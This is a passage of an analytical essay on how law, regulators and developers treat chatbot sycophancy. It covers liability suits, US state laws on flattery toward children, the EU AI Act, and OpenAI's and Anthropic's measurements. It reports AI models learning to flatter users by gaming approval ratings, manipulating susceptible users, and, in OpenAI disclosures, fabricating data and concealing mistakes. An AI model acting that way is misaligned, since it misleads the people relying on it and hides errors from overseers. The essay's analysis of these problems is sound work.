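Therefore, neither OpenAI nor a firm that built a study coach on GPT-4o can escape liability in such a case by arguing that the model learned to flatter on its own. But to hold either company liable, the plaintiff still has to prove that there was a defect or negligence and that it caused the harm.

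The law stops defendants from blaming the model, but they keep several other arguments. The rest of the section, given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flattery, and the study-coach firm could argue that most of the fault was OpenAI's. A jury would then have to decide how much of the fault belonged to each party.

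Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may make little difference to the Raine case, because OpenAI's reported defence is that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, which the law allows it to argue. Adam Raine also died before the law existed. The section doesn't mention earlier events, and courts usually presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of such events.

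### What plaintiffs still have to prove about causation

A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the defect. If the alleged defect is sycophancy, the right comparison is with a less sycophantic chatbot, not with no chatbot at all. In Bowen Wan's case, a court might have to ask whether she would have stopped her medication if the model had politely disagreed with her.

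The version of the model matters too. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's late-April update, and Wan died long after the company had withdrawn it. Evidence about that update can't show how the versions they used behaved, so their families need evidence such as the conversations themselves. In the Shamblin case, over the death of a 23-year-old man, the plaintiffs blame the upgrade to GPT-4o as a whole, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

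Causation is even harder to establish when another person's actions come between the chatbot and the harm. One federal suit concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to Courthouse News, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced him she was trying to kill him, and that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with the chatbot. A judge refused to pause the case in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but that ruling concerned parallel proceedings in state court, not whether the allegations are true.

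The type of harm can also limit a claim. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims over addictive design because state law requires a physical injury for product liability. Someone who lost only their savings after a chatbot praised their business plan might have their claim dismissed there for the same reason.

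Statistics may not be enough to prove an individual case, even if flattery does a lot of damage overall. If 10 of every 100,000 vulnerable users come to serious harm with a candid chatbot and 15 with a flattering one, flattery accounts for five of the 15 cases. The chance that it made the difference for any one of those 15 people is then only one in three, which falls short of "more likely than not". On statistics alone, a plaintiff could win only if flattery more than doubled the risk.

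No one has published real figures of this kind for chatbots, so plaintiffs have to rely on the details of each case. Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they can show what a person planned before the chatbot replied and whether the plan changed afterwards. They can also help the company, and OpenAI tried to use them this way by counting the times ChatGPT told Adam Raine to get help.

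## What the classification changes for regulators

A family that sues over a chatbot has to prove that it harmed a particular person, but regulators can often act against a practice that is merely likely to mislead or harm people. Most of the general rules they would use against a flattering chatbot don't mention dark patterns and don't require intent. Three American states passed laws in 2026 to limit how chatbots flatter children. California's legislature considered defining illegal flattery much as it defines dark patterns, but chose other wording.

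### Rules that need neither the label nor intent

In the United States, the FTC enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as a source of honest feedback on business ideas, but the chatbot praises almost every idea. The advertisement is misleading, and it probably affects whether people subscribe. It makes no difference whether the company wanted the flattery or training produced it by accident. The FTC would have a harder case if the company never promised honesty. It would have to argue that the praise itself misleads customers, or that the company should have told them how little the praise depends on the quality of the idea.

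A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A woman whose chatbot calls her plan for a village spa "outstanding" might invest her savings and lose them, which would be a substantial injury. People can avoid a harm only if they have some reason to expect it, and the trip-planning experiment suggests that flattery is easy to miss, which would weaken the company's defence that she should have asked an accountant. The company could also argue that many users enjoy warm answers, and the FTC would have to show that the chatbot could be warm without giving false assessments.

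A company's knowledge matters more when the FTC wants a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It can seek civil penalties when a company breaks one of the FTC's more specific rules, but only if the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct or the circumstances imply that it knew.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and test for harm to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry could still produce useful evidence about flattery, because outsiders know little about what companies measure before a release.

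Under Article 11 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can act against an unfair practice without proving that the trader intended it or was negligent. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He relied on that date when he cancelled, and ended up paying two providers at once. The Court treated the mistake as a misleading commercial practice, even though it was apparently innocent and affected only one person.

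A company therefore couldn't defend a chatbot's misleading answer under this directive merely by calling it an accident of training. But the directive protects only the decisions people make as customers. If a chatbot tells a man that his dull novel is brilliant and he buys a premium subscription to finish it, the flattery has affected a purchase. If he quits his job to write, the directive is much less useful, because leaving a job isn't a decision about the company's product.

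When flattery by a company's AI deceives consumers and affects what they buy, calling it a dark pattern would add little. The Digital Services Act describes dark patterns in its preamble but excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. European regulators therefore turn to the directive, which doesn't use the term.

### The attorneys general who adopted the label

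In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states sent a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The attorneys general wrote that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns" because such outputs subvert or impair people's autonomy. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes this passage and lists the letter's 16 requests.

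The attorneys general asked the companies to display permanent warnings about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs", so they evidently thought that a dark pattern such as flattery could arise by accident.

State regulators could already sue a company without calling its chatbot's behaviour a dark pattern, because state consumer-protection laws generally ban unfair or deceptive practices, much as the FTC Act does. But the term helps them argue that a loss of autonomy is itself a harm, which would be useful when a chatbot has distorted someone's judgment without costing them any money.

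The attorneys general asked companies to test for sycophancy before release, to recall products if they can't control dangerous sycophancy, and to notify users who may have received harmful answers. They also asked companies to keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions and to name the executives responsible for sycophantic outputs. Several of these requests would have been relevant to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released without testing for sycophancy.

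The letter doesn't oblige the companies to do any of this. It could still affect a later case, because a company that received it can hardly claim it wasn't warned about sycophancy.

The states have since gone further, with the June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI and suits by eight states in October. In the suits, the states claim that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer-protection laws, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Such laws require the states to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair or deceptive, not that they were dark patterns.

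### How California tried out a dark-pattern test

California nearly wrote the classification into law. Senator Stephen Padilla's bill SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots, changed a great deal before the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The table compares the March version (from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026), the June version (from the Assembly committee's analysis) and the enacted version (from GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026, which reproduces the official text).

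| Version | Rule on flattery | Rule on designs that impair choice |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Prevent "overly sycophantic responses" | No design or technique likely to impair a child's or parent's autonomy or choice, or their use of safety controls |
| June 2026 | Prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined by their effect on autonomy, decisions or choice | No dark patterns that keep people from using the safety features |
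| Enacted, September 2026 | Take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | No dark patterns in the interface for safety features and parental controls |

In the June version, "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". An answer was "excessively" sycophantic if it was likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which discussed sycophancy under the heading "GenAI dark patterns", explained that this wording came from the definition of a dark pattern in the state's privacy act.

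Under that version, a prosecutor would have had to prove a lot about the flattery's effects, though not that anyone wanted it. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that leaving school to sell trainers online is a visionary idea. The prosecutor would need to show that the main purpose or effect of the chatbot's validation was to increase engagement. An A/B test might help, but the company could answer that the main effect was to make children feel good, and that more use was a by-product. The prosecutor would also have to show that the validation was likely to substantially impair the child's judgment.

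The enacted text doesn't keep this definition. To enforce the new wording, a prosecutor can compare the praise with what the child did, without measuring engagement or autonomy. If a chatbot calls an ordinary school essay the work of a genius, the praise is out of proportion whatever the child does next. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company failed to take reasonable measures, so one such answer wouldn't be enough.

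A violation is easier to prove under the new wording, but the wording covers fewer kinds of sycophancy. "Praise or flattery" describes person sycophancy and doesn't naturally cover a chatbot that only agrees with a child's mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure flu. The June wording might have covered some agreement of this kind, since a chatbot can validate what someone wants to believe without complimenting them.

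Other parts of the law fill some of this gap. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the foreseeable risks to children, such as physical or severe psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. A chatbot that agreed with a child's plan to stop eating could break these rules even if it never praised the child.

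A company might dispute whether changing a chatbot's personality requires a new assessment. A modification counts as substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI expected users to find its April 2025 update fairly subtle, and a company with the same expectation might decide that it doesn't need a new assessment. Users would then discover the flattery that the assessment should have caught first.

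The law still defines "dark pattern" entirely by its effects, but it bans dark patterns only in the interface for the required safety features and controls. Hiding the switch for a child's daily time limit would be a clear example. The March version banned techniques that impair autonomy more generally, and a court might have applied it to flattery. Under the enacted law, a prosecutor who wants to stop excessive praise can use the clause on praise without having to call the praise a dark pattern.

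Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review. A company can either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The rule on flattery therefore protects adults only if the company applies it to everyone or fails to identify them as adults.

### When intent changes the penalty

Under California's law, intent still matters when a court sets the penalty. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

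The law doesn't define "intentional", but the word applies to the violation, which is failing to take reasonable measures, rather than to the flattery itself. Suppose a manager learns that the chatbot overpraises children's homework and shelves an available fix because it would reduce daily use. A prosecutor could plausibly call the violation intentional because the manager chose to leave children without the required protection, even if the flattery emerged by accident and the manager never wanted to mislead a child.

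Regulators can therefore use a company's internal records, such as messages, to judge both whether it took reasonable care and whether it deserves the higher penalty.

Children and their parents can also sue, but only over actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000. A teenager who only came to overrate his poetry because a chatbot praised it would have no claim, though a public prosecutor could still take action over the praise. Earlier versions of the bill expressly allowed punitive damages, but the enacted list of remedies doesn't mention them.

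### Washington's purpose and New York's flat ban

Washington and New York also passed laws on how chatbots treat minors. The table compares the wording of their rules on flattery with California's. Washington's wording comes from the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). New York's wording comes from the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the bill, written after both houses had passed it.

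| State | Behaviour | Words about purpose | Words about effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "excessive praise or flattery" | None in the rule on flattery | None in the rule on flattery |
| Washington | "excessive praise" | "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Techniques "which cause" the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship |
| New York | "flattery or sycophancy" | None | None |

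Washington's wording is the hardest to apply to learned flattery. The law requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause an emotional relationship to begin or continue, which seems to be a test of effect. But it lists praise as an example only if the praise is "designed to" create attachment or prolong use. If a model learned to flatter because users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, the company can argue that nobody designed the praise for either purpose.

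That argument is stronger than it would be under California's privacy act, because Washington's "designed to" refers to an aim, not an effect. The other examples on the list support this reading. Some include "designed to", but others, such as encouraging a minor to keep secrets from her parents, apply whatever the chatbot was designed to do. The legislators presumably had a reason for the difference.

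A regulator could reply that the list only gives examples. Praise that nobody designed to create attachment might still be a manipulative technique if it prolongs an emotional relationship. The regulator would then have to convince a court that "manipulative" doesn't itself require a purpose, which philosophers have debated for decades.

The company's choice of training signal could also show its purpose. If engineers rewarded a model for long conversations and it learned to prolong them by praising children, the engineers designed the training to prolong use, and a court might consider that enough to establish purpose. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings would be a harder case, because the engineers sought users' approval rather than their attachment.

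Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's bill regulating AI companion chatbots on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer-protection law, so both the state and private plaintiffs can sue. Private plaintiffs normally have to show an injury to their business or property, which will exclude many children who became attached to a chatbot but lost no money.

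New York's rule has no such wording about purpose. The state Assembly approved the bill unanimously on 5 June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, the banned features include those generating outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The word "sycophancy" could extend the ban to unwarranted agreement, which California's clause doesn't name.

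New York's wording also has no threshold such as "excessive". Suppose a six-year-old shows a chatbot a scribbled horse and it calls the drawing amazing. Most kind adults would say the same. In California, the child's age is part of the context, so the praise may be proportionate, but in New York the company would have to argue that the praise isn't flattery at all.

New York's law carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a company may have to delete unlawfully collected data and the models trained on it, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. Engadget reports that the law takes effect in six months, but Boston 25 News gives the date as 1 January.

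China's internet regulator also focused on purpose in the draft rules for human-like AI services it published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social contact, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. Learned flattery wouldn't obviously break that rule, because a company can have an innocent goal and still produce a chatbot that makes people dependent. The draft also banned using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, a rule that depends more on what happens to the user.

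### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to adults as well as children. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system from the market if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
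3. People therefore take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" describes the technique, and "the objective, or the effect" describes the distortion. This combination makes sense when a human chooses the technique. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot to flatter customers so that they'll like it, without wanting any of them to make a bad investment. The flattery is purposeful and the bad investment is only an effect, but that is enough for a breach if flattery counts as manipulative.

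Learned flattery is harder to bring under the ban because the technique itself has no manipulative purpose. On a strict reading, the ban doesn't apply when nobody chose to manipulate users. That reading would reward companies for leaving more to automated training, as any strict intent requirement does.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, largely reject the strict reading. They treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's autonomy or objectively aims to do so. They recognise that a system can learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation is a way to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ban can then apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation.

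The simulated chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to target susceptible users, fits this description well because its behaviour was systematic and depended on who the user was. A chatbot that occasionally praises a poor essay is a much weaker case, because it isn't clear that the praise has a purpose.

The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice could still decide that "purposefully" requires a human purpose, since the legislators included the word and it should mean something. In favour of the Commission's reading, it suits systems that learn their methods in training. The Act's preamble also gives it some support by making clear that a company need not have intended the significant harm.

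For most flattery, the requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle than the word "purposefully". When ChatGPT told a user in April 2025 that a soggy cereal café had potential, the user was joking and lost nothing. A regulator would have a better case if a chatbot regularly praised people for stopping their medication, because serious harm would then be likely. The regulator would still have to show that the praise changed people's decisions, and some would have stopped anyway.

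Article 5(1)(b) may be more useful for protecting children. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't include the word "purposefully". "Exploits" may suggest a purpose, but a regulator could argue that systematically taking advantage of children's trust is enough to count as exploiting it.

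Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When authorities set the amount, they must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. Neither ban uses the term "dark pattern", so proving that flattery is one wouldn't help a regulator establish a breach.

### Vague words and free speech

Business groups attacked New York's law as unconstitutionally vague and overly broad as soon as Hochul signed it, Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, raised a similar but more measured concern, telling reporters that the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The lawyers Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) also warned companies about ambiguous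 and undefined terms in Washington's bill, particularly because private plaintiffs can sue.

The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues disagreed with one another, which gives this criticism some support. If a trial depended on a borderline compliment, each side could probably find a qualified expert to support it. But on average the experts rated open, unwarranted praise as sycophantic, so a prosecutor can reduce the problem by starting with blatant cases.

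Ye and colleagues have a different complaint, that laws can define the consequences of sycophancy without naming the behaviours. California's June definition came close to doing this. An engineer who read it would know that validation mustn't impair a child's autonomy, but not which answers to remove. The enacted clause names a behaviour that an engineer can test for, but as a result it may cover harmless praise and miss harmful agreement.

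Legislators could reduce the vagueness by specifying a test, without returning to a standard based on effects. A regulator might require companies to submit the same 200 school essays to their models twice, once as a child's own work and once as a stranger's, and report how much more praise the child's version receives. Some difference would be reasonable, since teachers are gentler with children than reviewers are with strangers. A published limit on that difference would still be more predictable than the word "excessive". New York may be able to add such detail later, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) included a section on rulemaking when introduced in January.

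In the United States, companies can also argue that a law against flattery violates the First Amendment. The California Assembly committee's staff think that free speech protection is weaker when a machine produces the speech by itself. They rely partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. She suggested that when a company leaves a decision to an AI model, it may be unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice that the Constitution protects.

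If courts accept this view, learned flattery would be easier to regulate than deliberate flattery. A company that says nobody chose the compliments has a weak claim that they express its views. If it says instead that its staff designed a warm and admiring personality, it has a stronger free speech claim, but it also admits that the flattery was deliberate, which in Washington could help prove that the praise was "designed to" prolong use.

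This wouldn't defeat every constitutional objection. Barrett wrote only for herself, and users may have their own right to receive a chatbot's answers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the committee quotes in support, accepts that limits on an AI's speech might violate people's rights.

The committee's staff also defend the bill by saying it mostly covers narrow, abhorrent content that an adult would probably get into legal trouble for saying to a child. That description fits encouraging suicide or sexual conversation, but not flattery, because an adult who praises a child's drawing too much has done nothing illegal. The clause on praise therefore needs a different defence, such as evidence that constant automated praise harms children. The flattery experiments described so far mostly involved adults.

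### Where the label would change a case

Suppose a company releases an update in 2028 that makes its chatbot as flattering as GPT-4o was in April 2025, and people of all ages use it. Prosecutors in California could act on behalf of the children under the clause on excessive praise. If they also tried to prove that the praise was a dark pattern, they would have to show a substantial effect on the children's choices, but they would gain no new duty to enforce and no higher penalty.

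The dark pattern label could matter if the chatbot used flattery to get around a safeguard, for example by telling a 14-year-old that she is far too mature to need a time limit. A prosecutor might call this a dark pattern related to a parental control, though the company would answer that a sentence in a conversation isn't an interface design. Even then, the prosecutor would have an easier case under a separate requirement in the law for reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to get around parental controls.

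The clearest legal consequence is for consent under California's privacy rules. If a company's chatbot flattered adults into sharing their conversations for advertising, and a court accepted that this was a dark pattern, the company would lose its permission to use the data, which could cost it more than a fine.

The new state rules on flattery protect minors, so American regulators would have to use the general bans on unfair and deceptive practices to protect adults. The label "dark pattern" isn't part of the legal test, but the research behind it could help. Experiments that compare people's choices after flattery with their choices after a candid answer would be evidence of injury.

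The dark pattern label may become more important in Europe, where the European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and related practices. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. If the law bans dark patterns by their effects and treats a chatbot's answers as part of its design, regulators could use it against flattery that misleads adults without having to prove the significant harm that the AI Act requires. If it covers only buttons, menus and other screen elements, regulators would still have to rely on existing rules.

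## What the classification changes for developers

Developers can deal with flattery long before a regulator or court gets involved, because they choose the training signals and decide which version to release. Their response depends on whether they see flattery as a product defect, a safety issue or a dark pattern.

### Three ways to treat the same update

Suppose a company is about to release an update. In tests, the new version praises weak business plans more often than the old one, and 2% more users come back each day.

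If the company treats the flattery as a defect, an engineer measures it, logs it as a bug and looks for a fix. Engineers prioritise it alongside other bugs, and the company may well release the update before the bug is fixed, as it would with a page that loads slowly.

If the company treats the flattery as a safety issue, it sets a limit in advance and holds back any version that exceeds it, even if the product team is keen to launch.

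Under both approaches, the extra visits count in the update's favour, even if flattery caused them. If the flattery is a dark pattern, the extra visits are instead a reason to suspect the update. The company has a conflict of interest, because it gains from the behaviour it has to judge, so people whose targets depend on daily use shouldn't decide alone whether the praise is acceptable.

| | Defect | Safety issue | Dark pattern |
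|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the chatbot behave as intended? | Is the flattery bad enough to stop the launch? | Does the company gain because users are misled? |
| Who decides | The team that builds the product | Safety reviewers | Someone who doesn't gain from the metric |
| How extra daily use counts | As a benefit | As a benefit, within the limit | As a possible symptom |
| What follows | A fix, now or later | A delay until the flattery falls | A test of what caused the gain, with results open to outsiders |

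A company can combine these approaches, and it has to measure the flattery in any case. OpenAI uses the first two. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says that training can accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. It says it treats this as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec until they agree.

Treating flattery as a defect has a weakness, because a company that writes its own specification can get rid of the defect by editing the specification. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and a log of changes, so outsiders could at least notice such an edit.

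### What OpenAI promised after the rollback

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to the safety approach. It promised to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour and seek broader public feedback on its defaults.

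OpenAI now announces many small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 in January 2026. In March, an update to GPT-5.3 reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to keep chatting. Neither note lists known limitations, although a June 2025 note on voice mode did.

Users can also choose a base style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, and changed the Spec in response to some of their disagreements with it (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Such a survey usefully complements thumbs-up ratings because people answer it when no chatbot has just praised them.

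It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch over flattery, since the public may never hear about a version that a company holds back. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The withdrawal was quick, but it didn't prevent the launch, and OpenAI didn't mention flattery.

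OpenAI lists sycophancy among the behaviours it assesses separately, but the results are hard to find. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the flagship model released in September, has sections on health, hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users. None of the headings in those sections mentions sycophancy. The headings on health and hallucinations in the October report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), don't mention it either. Some of the tests may detect flattery, but the headings don't point to a sycophancy rate that readers could compare across models.

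OpenAI has published more about distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, and gives baseline tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI measured the reduction itself, against its own standard of good behaviour, and a model that handles a crisis well can still overpraise a business plan.

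The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's system cards leave out a lot that Anthropic includes in its own. This makes the two companies harder to compare.

### An update that reduced flattery

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 that free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan get, aiming for shorter answers and less "overly flattering language". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The main model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans didn't change.

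The new version made more factual errors than OpenAI's release from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). It still made fewer errors than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, adjusted for length. On a harder set of questions, it fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

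These figures can't show whether reducing the flattery caused the errors, because OpenAI also made the answers about 12% shorter. Infobae reports that OpenAI's note didn't compare how much the two versions flatter people, so readers can't tell how much flattery the update removed.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise about known limitations here. It disclosed the errors in an addendum to the system card, but the short announcement doesn't mention them, and few users of a free chatbot are likely to read a system card.

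### Accuracy at OpenAI, character at Anthropic

Ye and colleagues compared how OpenAI and Anthropic explain their objection to sycophancy. They conclude that OpenAI mainly treats it as a failure to provide accurate information, which focuses on the user's position. Anthropic treats it as a character flaw in someone the user trusts, which focuses on the user as a person.

Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage excessive engagement, and it calls flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation "corrosive". OpenAI differs only in emphasis. In its February 2025 Model Spec, it had already objected to a chatbot that behaves like "a sponge that doles out praise".

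The reason a company gives can still affect which problems it looks for. A developer concerned with accuracy will catch a chatbot that drops its correct answer about antibiotics and flu, while one concerned with character has more reason to notice a chatbot that calls a hopeless spa plan outstanding. Either could miss the house survey summary that leaves out the damp, because every sentence in it is true and its tone may be sober. Ye and colleagues reviewed the documents in May 2026 and found that neither company clearly addressed such implicit forms of sycophancy.

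OpenAI has since partly filled this gap. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a later post by Mowshowitz, quotes an example from the revision of 29 October 2026. A user who said in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' views and not silently slant the news towards his politics. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

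The revised Spec also covers a case similar to the angry message to a sister. OpenAI says a person might regret sending an angry email, and wants the model to raise this where appropriate but leave the decision to the user. It warns that a model that optimises for "immediate approval" fails people in cases they didn't foresee.

But OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and context. Praise such as "outstanding" is both style and assessment. Treating it as style leaves it to the kind of feedback that rewarded flattery in April 2025, while treating it as an assessment puts it under the firmer rules on honesty and objectivity. It would help if OpenAI said which rules take priority.

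The Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants its chatbots to do than of what they do. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### Why a claimed reduction is hard to check

In April 2026 Anthropic published sycophancy rates for about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on artificial examples, which cut sycophancy about relationships by roughly half. The improvement carried over to other subjects.

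Anthropic's work is a good example of treating flattery as a defect. The company found the subject where the problem was worst, trained Claude to flatter less and measured again. But it was assessing its own model, and if the 25% rate for relationships fell by half, Claude would still flatter people on that subject more often than it originally did on average across all subjects.

The rate also depends heavily on which conversations a company examines. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Suppose a company tests 1,000 conversations and users push back in 400 of them. At Claude's rates, 126 conversations would be sycophantic, or 12.6%. If users push back in only 100 of the next 1,000, the total falls to 99, or 9.9%. The company could then report that sycophancy had fallen by about a fifth, even though it had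 not changed the model.

People may push back more on sensitive subjects, where Claude might flatter them anyway, so the 18% figure doesn't prove that pushback causes flattery. Still, Ye and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use single questions or brief exchanges, so they can miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because SycEval, which uses factual disputes, and ELEPHANT, which uses personal advice, rank the same models in opposite order. For example, one chatbot might give way whenever someone disputes a date but tell a man frankly that he owes his sister an apology, while another defends every date but assures him that he did nothing wrong. SycEval would rank the first as more sycophantic and ELEPHANT the second, so a company could truthfully quote whichever result suited it.

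Ye and colleagues note that developers now pay particular attention to making models resist factual pushback, while other training incentives may still favour validating users in personal conversations. This could explain why GPT-5 still did badly on ELEPHANT after OpenAI trained it to flatter less. A company's claim to have reduced sycophancy means little unless the company names the behaviour it measured and describes the conversations it used.

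### What a dark-pattern approach would add

OpenAI comes closest to the dark-pattern approach in "No other objectives", a section it added to the Spec in September 2025. There, it commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

This is a promise about OpenAI's intentions. A model that learns from thumbs-up ratings to flatter users doesn't obviously break it, because the engineers were pursuing users' approval rather than revenue or users' time. The word "non-beneficial" also leaves OpenAI to judge which hours of chatting are good for people, although it has an interest in the answer. A company that took this conflict of interest seriously could do several things that neither of the other approaches requires.

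A developer could keep a record of its reward signals and their weights, with the names of the people who approved each change and their reasons. OpenAI leaves such training details out of its Model Spec because they change. An auditor could inspect the record without the developer having to publish it.

The auditor couldn't tell from the weights alone whether training favoured flattery. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and scores candid answers 1 point higher than flattering ones, while the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 and scores flattering answers 5 points higher. After weighting, candour gains 0.8 points and flattery gains 1.0, so the combined score favours flattery. The record would therefore also need to include each signal's scores for a fixed set of candid and flattering answers.

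The company could also find out how much of a rise in daily use comes from flattery. It could randomly assign users to the old version, the new version, or the new version with the flattery trained out. If 50%, 53% and 51% of them, respectively, came back each day, flattery would account for about two of the three extra percentage points. The comparison works only if removing the flattery changes nothing else, and the October update showed that other things can change too.

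Even then, the company would have to ask whether the extra visits helped people. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help, but people can remain satisfied with bad advice if they never see better advice. Researchers could return to users a month later, show them a candid answer to the same question and ask which answer they would rather have had.

If the tests showed that flattery was misleading people, the company would have a duty to act on the result, much as a business must under California's rule on privacy interfaces. It could change the model or publish its reasons for not changing it. OpenAI could extend an existing process to flattery. In September 2026 it disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, including fabricated data and concealed mistakes, and set up a system for tracking and reporting such cases. The Insider's *OpenAI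 раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей и представила систему отслеживания* reports that OpenAI admitted it had been disclosing them less often than it should.

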